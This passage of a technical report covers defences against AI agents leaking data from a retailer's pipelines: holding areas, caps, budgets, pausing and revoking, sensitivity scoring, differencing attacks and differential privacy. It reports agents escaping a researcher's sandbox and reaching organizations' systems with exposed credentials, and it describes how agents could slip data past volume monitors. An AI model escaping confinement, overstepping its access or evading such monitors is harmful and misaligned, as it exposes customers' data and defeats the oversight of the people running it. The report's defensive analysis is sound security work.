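
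If partner_agent puts all 2,000,000 customers' records in the outbox, the partner receives none of them. The monitor no longer has to be faster than the agent, because the agent can't release the file. The check can take ten seconds or ten minutes, as long as an approved file arrives before the partner needs it.

The agent must also lose write access to the file before the check begins. Otherwise it could swap in a different file between the check and the upload. The checking program can copy the rows to a table that only it can write to, then check and send that copy.

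Holding areas work well for files but badly for anything the agent needs immediately. When revenue_agent reads rows into its conversation, they go to the model provider at once. The retailer could put a program between the database and the model that holds back any result above 100 rows, but an agent that explores data would constantly exceed this limit. A cap or budget is more practical for that kind of work.

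The controls treat honest work that exceeds a limit differently:

| Control | Customer rows that could leave at 5,000 a second | Effect on an honest run over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 80 minutes | 2,000,000 | None until someone responds |
| 60-second limit on each query | 300,000 per query | The query fails partway |
| 60,000-row cap on the night's file | 60,000 | The upload stops partway |
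| 5 GB limit on bytes billed | 2,000,000 | BigQuery refuses the query |
| Holding area with a count | None, if the check finds the error | The complete file waits for approval |

For the partner's file, the holding area is the best choice. On the sale day with 62,000 orders, the checking program would find 62,000 matching orders and could release the file without waking anyone. The retailer should still keep the cap on the final upload, in case the checking program has a fault.

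### Meta's daily data-access budget

A data-access budget limits how much data one user or agent may read or move in a set period. In 2025, Meta described such a budget as part of a system for giving employees access to its data warehouse. Employees exploring data often need only a small part of a restricted table, and waiting for full permission takes time. The system can instead let them see a limited amount, which Meta calls a partial data preview.

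Two AI agents handle the request. One acts for the employee and works out why they need the data, using their recent tasks, posts, documents and queries. The other acts for the data's owner. It looks up what the table contains and the owner's rules for sharing it, then uses a language model to decide whether to allow the query and explain why.

Meta limits these decisions in three ways. Each employee has a daily budget based on how much data they typically access. Meta calls this budget its first line of defense. The system also examines how each query is structured, including whether it combines rows into totals or takes a random sample. Finally, software checks the owner agent's decision against a risk calculation based on fixed rules, in case the agent malfunctions or someone attacks it.

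The budget could help the retailer with the agent that answers analysts' questions. If that agent could read only 5,000 rows a day from crm.customers, reading the whole table would take 400 days instead of 400 seconds, giving people far more time to notice. But an analyst who legitimately needs 8,000 rows would have to ask for an exception or finish the next day.

If the software deducts rows from an agent's budget only after a query ends, an agent with one row left could still read 2,000,000. If an agent with 5,000 rows left starts ten queries at once, each may be allowed all 5,000, and together they could return 50,000. The software can prevent both problems by reserving part of the budget before each query starts and stopping the query when it has used its share.

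Checking the shape of a query would also need care, because a rule that treated all aggregates as low risk would allow the earlier LISTAGG query. That query returned 400,000 email addresses in one row, but it is technically an aggregate, just as a sales total is.

Meta tests its system every day on real past requests, using measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that the system identifies). Its 2025 description of the system includes no error rates, so readers can't tell how often the system refuses honest requests or allows harmful ones. Meta designed the budget for employees and named agents that access data on people's behalf as an area for further work, so the retailer would have to decide whether an analyst's five agents share one budget or get one each. A shared budget is safer, because with separate budgets, starting another agent would raise the total limit.

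### WorkOS and the Indian organizations

WorkOS, which sells sign-in and security software to developers, lost customer data to an AI agent in October 2026. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent belonged to a security researcher and had escaped its testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), a news report that quotes the company's bulletin, gives this timeline:

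| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 25 | First confirmed access to an internal sales tool |
| October 30 | The agent retrieves records in bulk, then an employee notices unusually high use of a connected system |
| October 30–31 | WorkOS takes the tool off the internet and revokes or replaces credentials for connected services |
| November 2 | WorkOS publishes its first notice and starts telling customers |

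The tool accepted requests from the internet and didn't limit their rate. It also accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for local use. The agent took contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and customer conversations. WorkOS didn't say how many customers were affected. The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted the data without sharing it.

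The high volume led an employee to notice the problem, but only after the bulk retrieval had ended. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring hadn't flagged the activity. ARTEX is the attack-testing software that the researcher's agent used. A rate limit would have slowed the retrieval and might have given the employee time to interrupt it. The first access, five days earlier, may not have produced enough traffic for a volume monitor to detect.

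Other attacks have been much faster. Help Net Security cites a case from Microsoft in which an agent went from searching GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stealing data in five minutes. A log that arrives after 45 minutes would be too late to stop that theft.

The Indian government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued an advisory on October 15, 2026 about AI models that had reached the live systems of organizations in India during research and evaluation. The models used exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions to read business records, including personal data. None of the organizations detected the access, according to Aryan in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. The models' developers found it in internal reviews and told CERT-In.

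CERT-In didn't name the developers, but a senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The official said the damage was relatively limited because the companies had found the activity and alerted the government in time.

These cases are good evidence that an organization can fail to notice an agent reading its records. They are weaker evidence about volume monitoring, because it isn't clear from the published accounts whether the Indian organizations counted rows or how much data the agents read. The cases also don't establish how often detection fails, because CERT-In learned of them from AI developers and might not have heard about another organization that caught an agent and dealt with it privately.

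The agents were also outsiders, unlike the retailer's pipeline agents. The retailer knows when partner_agent should run, which login it uses and how many rows it should send, so an unusual transfer should be easier to recognize. But partner_agent already has a valid credential and a permitted route to the partner, which an outsider would first have to find, and its transfers would not trigger alarms meant to detect outsiders.

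Monitoring sometimes detects outside agents. Cathedral, a security startup, used agents to enter Anthropic's systems through flaws in other companies' software. Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents had already reached salary information and internal messages by the time they lost access. It isn't clear whether data volume triggered the alert.

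### Alerting, pausing and revoking

When the retailer's monitor raises an alarm, it can alert a person, pause the agent or revoke its credential. Each choice has a different cost if it turns out to be wrong:

| Response | If the transfer was honest | If the transfer was a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Someone spends time checking it | Data keeps leaving until they act |
| Pause the agent | The file may be late | The leak stops, but a thief may still have a working credential |
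| Revoke the credential | Every job that uses the credential fails until someone replaces it | The thief has to find another way in |

**Alerting alone** is a reasonable response to small, repeated excesses. If a CUSUM suggests that partner_agent has been sending about 1,000 extra rows a night, waiting until morning to investigate does little harm, provided someone finishes before the next upload. Alerting alone is too slow for a fast copy, because the agent could send the customer table three times if a person took 20 minutes to wake up and sign in.

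**Pausing** can be automatic. In Snowflake, an administrator or a monitoring program with the right permissions can disable the agent's login:

```sql
ALTER USER partner_agent SET DISABLED = TRUE;
```

The retailer can stop the transfer by disabling the agent's login, which blocks new sessions, and ending its running queries. The agent's settings and permissions stay as they were, so a person can later enable the login again and restart the job. The retailer should save the agent's conversation and the partial file before restarting the job.

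Whether to pause automatically depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose a needless pause costs $500 in staff time and late deliveries. If p is the share of alarms that are real, pausing is worthwhile when:

p × loss prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a needless pause

For the company with 10,000 runs a day in the previous section, each real alarm came with about 111 false ones, so automatic pauses would be worthwhile only if pausing a real leak prevented an average loss of more than $55,500. When narrow permissions let the company monitor only 200 runs, each real alarm came with about 2.2 false ones. That lowered the threshold to about $1,100, making automatic pauses much easier to justify.

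Volume monitoring can only prevent the loss of data that hasn't left yet. If the customer table is already in the partner's bucket, pausing partner_agent won't retrieve it. The retailer has to ask the partner to delete the file and confirm that nobody copied it. Pausing may still prevent another leak the next night.

Pausing a service that many customers depend on does far more harm than delaying one file. ConnectWise, a software company, suspended its cloud backup service and two related services after attackers gained access in October 2026. It expected recovery to take several days, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The intrusion was real, but the same response to a false alarm would have been very expensive. For a pipeline with a hard deadline, such as payroll, the retailer should have a tested way to finish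 the job by hand before it allows automatic pauses.

**Revoking a credential** makes most sense when there are signs of theft, such as a new network address or a query that matches no scheduled job. Pausing the agent's software won't stop a thief from using the credential elsewhere. Disabling the login would stop them, but the stolen credential would work again as soon as someone re-enabled the login. Revoking doesn't help with a mistaken join, because the agent would make the same mistake with a new credential.

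Aryan reports that agents in the Indian cases found and reused the same exposed credentials in separate operations. CERT-In advises replacing compromised credentials and removing them from the code's history, according to Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents*. In the separate criminal attacks that CERT-In investigated, attackers returned with larger attacks on victims who had fixed only some of the weaknesses.

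Revoking a key may not end access immediately, because many systems exchange the key for a temporary access token that can keep working until it expires. The retailer should therefore also disable the login, then issue a new key before enabling the login again.

A wrong decision does more harm when pipelines share a credential. If five pipelines sign in as etl_service, revoking its key stops all five, so people may hesitate to revoke it. CERT-In recommends that companies give each run of an agent its own short-lived, limited identity, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. Revoking that identity would affect only one run, and a stolen identity would soon expire even if nobody revoked it.

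CERT-In also advises AI developers to stop an agent automatically if it uses unauthorized credentials or reaches someone else's systems. An independent person should be able to stop or restart it, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. The retailer could adopt a similar arrangement, in which software pauses partner_agent as soon as a transfer reaches the cap and a person then decides whether to resume the job or revoke the credential. The agent shouldn't be able to lift the pause, since it may be trying to finish the transfer that triggered it.

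## What can still leak when the names and the volumes look right?

Some leaks use only permitted tables and destinations and move an ordinary amount of data. Caps, alarms and pauses miss them because these controls act only when a count looks wrong. To find these leaks, the retailer has to check what the data contains, whom it concerns and what the recipient could work out from it.

### A few valuable rows

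If partner_agent adds 50 customers' names and email addresses to the nightly file as extra rows, the row count rises by only 0.025 standard deviations. A password adds at most one row, though leaking it could do more harm than leaking a month of orders. No usable volume threshold is low enough to catch either addition.

One remedy is to weight each row by its sensitivity. Harel and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, the M-score, in 2012. Vavilis, Petković and Zannone (2014), in *Data Leakage Quantification*, set out the calculation:

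row score = min(1, sum of the row's sensitivity values) × 1/m

M-score = n^(1/x) × highest row score

An expert gives each sensitive value a number between 0 and 1. The variable m is the number of rows in the source table that share a given row's identifying details, so a row that could describe any of 100 people counts a hundredth as much as one that fits a single person. The number of rows that leave is n, and x sets how much n affects the score. Doubling the score takes twice as many rows when x is 1 and four times as many when x is 2.

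The retailer might give an order a sensitivity of 0.01. If 100 rows share each order's identifying details, its row score is 0.0001. A customer record and a password both get a row score of 1. With x set to 1, the results are:

| Contents of the file | M-score | Sum of row scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 orders | 4 | 4 |
| 50 customers | 50 | 50 |
| 40,000 orders and one password | 40,001 | 5 |
| 40,000 orders and 50 customers | 40,050 | 54 |

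The M-score correctly ranks 50 customers above 40,000 orders, and it rises sharply when the file includes a password. But it barely distinguishes one password from 50 customers, because it applies the highest row score to the whole file.

Vavilis and colleagues criticized the M-score for this. In their example, four leaks of patient records all had an M-score of 2, although one listed mostly serious illnesses and another mostly flu and migraine. Their measure, L-Severity, adds up the row scores and removes the upper limit of 1 on each row's sensitivity. It scored the four leaks from 1.15 to 2.9. The last column of the table above works the same way. On normal nights that sum has a standard deviation of 2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2, so a single password would raise it by five standard deviations.

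L-Severity's ratings of ten leaks from a test hospital system agreed fully with security experts' ratings in seven cases and partly in two. In the tenth, L-Severity rated the leak as medium because it contained few records, while the experts rated it high because the records were so sensitive. Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but the tenth was a small, valuable leak like the ones the retailer is trying to catch. The retailer should therefore also hold any file that contains even one row above a chosen sensitivity, whatever the total.

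Scoring every value by hand would take too long, so under L-Severity experts can score broad categories, such as "medication", and specific values inherit the score. The software raises the score if a value reveals something worse, for example if 90% of the patients who take a certain drug have HIV. The software also counts the query's filter as part of the leak, so a plain list of names is sensitive if the query selected customers who had complained about a health problem.

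These scores still depend on someone knowing what a column contains. If a customer typed a password into a delivery note, the password would get the note's low score. The value of m can also be misleading, because the recipient may have other information. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that AI agents can identify people by combining outside data with clues that are too weak to identify anyone on their own. A row that fits 100 of the retailer's customers might fit only one person in the partner's delivery records.

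### Customer rows in place of orders

Reconciling row counts won't reveal that partner_agent has replaced 1,000 orders with 1,000 customer records, and checking the byte count hardly helps. A name and an email address take up 45 bytes and an order takes up 100, so the average row shrinks from 100 bytes to about 98.6, which is 0.7 standard deviations below normal.

Comparing order numbers catches rows that don't belong to the night's orders, but not a row with a genuine order number and an email address in place of the product name. The checking program therefore has to examine every column. It can require each product to appear in the retailer's catalog and each quantity to be a plausible whole number.

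Leak-detection software also searches outgoing data for keywords and patterns, such as the format of an email address, or uses a text classifier. These methods work on data in its original form but may miss data that the agent has reworded or encoded. They can also raise false alarms about a product that shares its name with a customer.

For a fixed file, the program can do a stronger check by running an approved query on sales.orders to produce the expected file itself, then comparing every value with the agent's version. Any substitution then causes a mismatch, however the agent disguised it. The program should also sort the rows before upload, because their order can carry information. In principle, the order of 40,000 distinct rows can encode about 69 KB, enough for more than 2,700 email addresses.

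But if the program can produce the correct file, the retailer could upload that file instead of using an agent for the nightly delivery. The agent could still draft changes to the query for a person to review.

When a task has no single correct answer, such as translating product descriptions or tidying addresses, a person can read a random sample of the output. If 1,000 of the 40,000 rows are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 50 are wrong, the chance falls to about 12%, so sampling is a poor defense against small leaks.

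### Subtracting one total from another

The retailer gives its personnel managers an agent that can read hr.staff but return only totals. The company has 100 employees, only one of whom works in the West region. The agent returns two rows, neither of which describes an individual. One is the total annual pay for all employees, 5,000,000, and the other is the total without the West, 4,870,000. The difference shows that the employee in the West earns 130,000.

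Dwork writes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that this kind of problem remains even after an organization has settled who may access data, where it may flow and what it may be used for. Both queries read a permitted table and return a permitted kind of answer to a permitted person.

The usual first defense is a minimum group size. Snowflake's *Aggregation policies* describes a setting that requires every query on a table to combine at least a given number of rows. Groups that are too small go into an unlabeled remainder group. In Snowflake's example, a query computes the average height of mountains in each state, with a minimum group size of three. New Hampshire has three mountains in the table and gets its own average. Vermont has two and Massachusetts has one, so they are averaged together with no state name.

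With a minimum of 20, a query for pay by region would hide the West in a similar way. But the two totals above cover 100 and 99 employees, so both would pass even with a minimum of 50. AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, a guide to its Clean Rooms service for analyzing shared data, calls this a differencing attack and warns that a minimum for each query doesn't prevent it. Snowflake similarly warns that someone who tries enough queries may discover a value from a single row, and recommends aggregation policies for partners the data's owner already trusts. It's hard to trust an agent that way when an injected note might influence its queries.

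A query can also expose one person's data despite a minimum group size. Snowflake counts rows by default, so 20 orders from one customer would satisfy a minimum of 20. Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies* explains how to count distinct people or households instead. In Clean Rooms, the minimum doesn't apply to a simple count over one table with no grouping or join, so a narrowly filtered count may return 1.

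A company can apply the minimum group size to agents alone. A blog post from Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, gives a Snowflake policy that requires groups of at least five when an agent runs the query but doesn't restrict people's queries. According to the post, the policy is lost when dbt, a tool for building tables, recreates the table. A step after the rebuild has to attach it again, or later queries will run without it.

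### Query limits and reconstruction

Limiting the number of queries reduces how many people an attacker can expose. Since October 2025, AWS Clean Rooms has offered data access budgets, which cap how many times collaborators can analyze a table (AWS, 2025). A budget can renew every day, week or month, or cover the table's whole lifetime.

Differencing needs only two queries, so no practical query limit prevents it entirely. If the personnel agent could run 100 queries a day, it could request one salary total for all 100 staff and 99 totals that each left out a different person. This would reveal 99 salaries, and the last follows by subtraction. The same limit protects a large table much better, because exposing 2,000,000 customers one at a time would take about 55 years.

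Software could compare each query with earlier ones and refuse to give a total for a group that differs from an earlier group by one person. But a revealing combination may be spread over many queries. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a framework for training models to protect private data when they query databases, lists several such patterns, including small changes to a filter's boundaries and harmless queries that conceal the revealing ones.

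*Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) proved that making the answers slightly inaccurate doesn't solve the problem either. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof with a table of n people, each with a yes-or-no secret. The attacker knows everything else in the table and asks how many people in various groups have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to αn, where α is the maximum error as a share of the whole table.

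If an attacker asks about every possible group of the n people in a dataset, and each answer is off by at most αn, then any set of guesses that fits all the answers to within that error is wrong for at most 4αn people. When α is 5%, the attacker learns at least 80% of the secrets.

To see why, suppose the guesses are wrong for more than 4αn people. More than 2αn of those people must have the same kind of error, such as a guess of "no" when the truth is "yes". The attacker has already asked about exactly that group, and the true and guessed counts for it differ by more than 2αn. That is impossible, because both counts must be within αn of the same answer and so can differ by at most 2αn.

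Asking about every group takes 2ⁿ questions, which is impractical for more than a few dozen people. In their second result, Dinur and Nissim recover most of the secrets with a number of random questions roughly proportional to n, provided the errors are well below √n. For 100 employees, √n is 10, so a few hundred answers with errors of one or two people could be enough. An agent that runs 100 queries a minute would finish in a few minutes.

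Reconstruction also works in practice. Cohen and colleagues report that some of them successfully attacked Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent it. The US Census Bureau demonstrated reconstruction on a larger scale in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Wang and colleagues' tests showed that agents can rebuild protected records from permitted queries.

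### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much an answer can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two versions of a table that differ by one person's record. A method of answering, M, is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε makes the two versions hard to tell apart. Including someone's record can make any answer at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1.

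The standard way to protect a total is to add random noise whose average size is the most one person could add to the total, divided by ε. If no salary exceeds 200,000 and ε is 1, the average noise is 200,000, or 4% of total pay. The difference between the two noisy totals has a standard deviation of 400,000, so it reveals little about a salary of 130,000.

Larger groups need less noise relative to their totals. If the retailer counts at most $1,000 per customer toward a day's revenue of $2,400,000, the average noise is $1,000, or 0.04% of the total, which would be accurate enough for a sales report. Differential privacy wouldn't work for the partner's file, though, because the partner needs exact orders.

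Someone could ask for both pay totals 100 times and average the answers. The standard deviation of the difference between the two averages would fall to 40,000, which would start to reveal the salary. Each answer therefore has to use up part of a privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so those 200 answers would use up a total ε of 200.

Snowflake keeps a tally of this kind and rejects queries that would exceed the budget. The tally resets every week by default so that analysts can study new data, according to Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets*. A weekly reset makes sense for a table of new orders but much less for hr.staff, where most salaries stay the same for a year and an analyst could spend 52 weekly budgets on the same figures. The retailer should choose a longer period if Snowflake offers one, or set a much lower weekly limit. Changing only the limit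 resets the period to its default, so the administrator has to specify both.

Snowflake acknowledges that academic researchers recommend stricter settings. But it argues that real attackers have less computing power and outside data than the theory assumes, and that analysts don't want to lose access by misusing it. The second argument is weak for an agent, because an injected instruction can misdirect the agent without the analyst knowing.

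### Transfers split among agents and days

Sixteen pipelines send files to accounts owned by the same partner. Each pipeline's row count has a standard deviation of 2,000, and on the same night each one sends an extra 2,000 customer records. This raises each pipeline's standard score by only 1, so none is likely to reach the threshold of 3.

Counting rows across the whole destination makes the extra rows easier to detect. The total rises by 32,000 rows, but if the pipelines vary independently, its standard deviation is only 2,000 × √16 = 8,000, so the combined score is 4. In general, adding up k similar, independent pipelines multiplies the score by √k.

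The calculation fails if all the files grow together on busy days. In the extreme case, the standard deviation of the total is 32,000 and the score stays at 1. Comparing the total with the number of orders that day removes much of this shared variation.

The retailer should also count by source, because a group of agents may copy the same table to different places:

| How the transfer is split | Count by agent | Count by source table | Count by destination |
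|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents, one table, one destination | May miss it | May find it | May find it |
| Many agents, one table, many destinations | May miss it | May find it | May miss it |
| Many agents, many tables, one destination | May miss it | May miss it | May find it |
| Many agents, many tables, many destinations | May miss it | May miss it | May miss it |

The retailer can look for transfers split over several days by keeping weekly and monthly totals for each table and destination. These totals have the same strengths and weaknesses as the running totals for a single slow leak.

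AWS's *AccessBudget* describes a per-table budget that covers all queries and jobs in a collaboration, so dividing the work among agents doesn't increase it, but use is unlimited by default. For differential privacy, AWS applies one budget to all protected tables in a collaboration because the same person may appear in several of them. Snowflake calculates privacy loss separately for each account, so two partners with separate accounts could each use a full budget and compare their results. AWS advises data owners to assume that the other parties are working together.

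Counting by source works only if reads from copies, such as scratch tables, count toward the original's total. A leak can also be hard to notice in a heavily used table. If legitimate jobs return 4,000,000 rows from it every day, an extra 20,000 rows is an increase of only 0.5%.

Recipients may also receive different columns rather than different rows. One supplier might get customer numbers with purchases, while another gets customer numbers with names. Either file might be acceptable alone, but together they show what each person bought. The retailer can prevent a direct match by using different customer numbers for each supplier, but the suppliers might still match people by date, place and product.

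### Summaries, logs and memory

Every morning, revenue_agent posts a short explanation of the revenue figures in a chat channel that 200 employees can read. One day it reports that sales in the North fell because a named customer canceled a large order. The agent exported no rows and used an approved channel, but it disclosed the customer's canceled order to people who had no need to know about it.

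In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that personal data can appear in an agent's queries, tool requests, reasoning and messages to other agents, as well as in its final message. They cite tests of groups of agents in which the internal messages exposed much more than the final answers did. A filter that checks only the morning post would miss an email address in an error log that an outside support company can read.

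If an agent saves a note about one customer in its memory, it may repeat the note weeks later to a different employee. Deleting crm.customers wouldn't delete the note. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that fully handles deleting data already in an agent's memory, so the safest choice for a nightly job is to start each run with an empty memory.

The retailer can keep most raw rows out of the agent's context. For the morning post, software can insert the regional totals into a fixed template, which leaves no room for a customer's name. This makes the post less useful, because it no longer explains why sales fell. When a table has an aggregation policy, Snowflake prevents queries from logging its columns through user-defined functions, but this doesn't control what the agent's own software records.

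If the explanation has to be free text, another program can check it before it is posted. *TM-Score* (Vartanian and Shabtai) extends the M-score to text and to people who gradually see more and more sensitive material. A score for each message could catch a list of names, but it would be more likely to miss "our largest customer in Leeds", which may identify someone without naming them.

One broader defense is to attach labels that follow data through an agent's work. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend this because it was the only approach in their survey that covered both combined disclosures and inference across sessions. Wang and colleagues argue that the database should limit what a series of queries can reveal together and track where the agent's evidence came from. Their attack tests don't show how well these proposals would work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tested safeguards against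 identifying people. The safeguards reduced the risk, but some also made the agents worse at legitimate work.

Lahjouji and Colaco consider applying a single privacy budget to a whole session of queries an open problem. They also found no benchmark that follows an agent through databases, files, tools, memory and messages under one privacy policy, so a company has to test its own agents. The retailer could add a few invented customers to a test copy of crm.customers, run its agents on the copy, and search every summary, log and memory file for the invented names. A match would prove that customer data leaks. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because an agent can describe a person without using their name.
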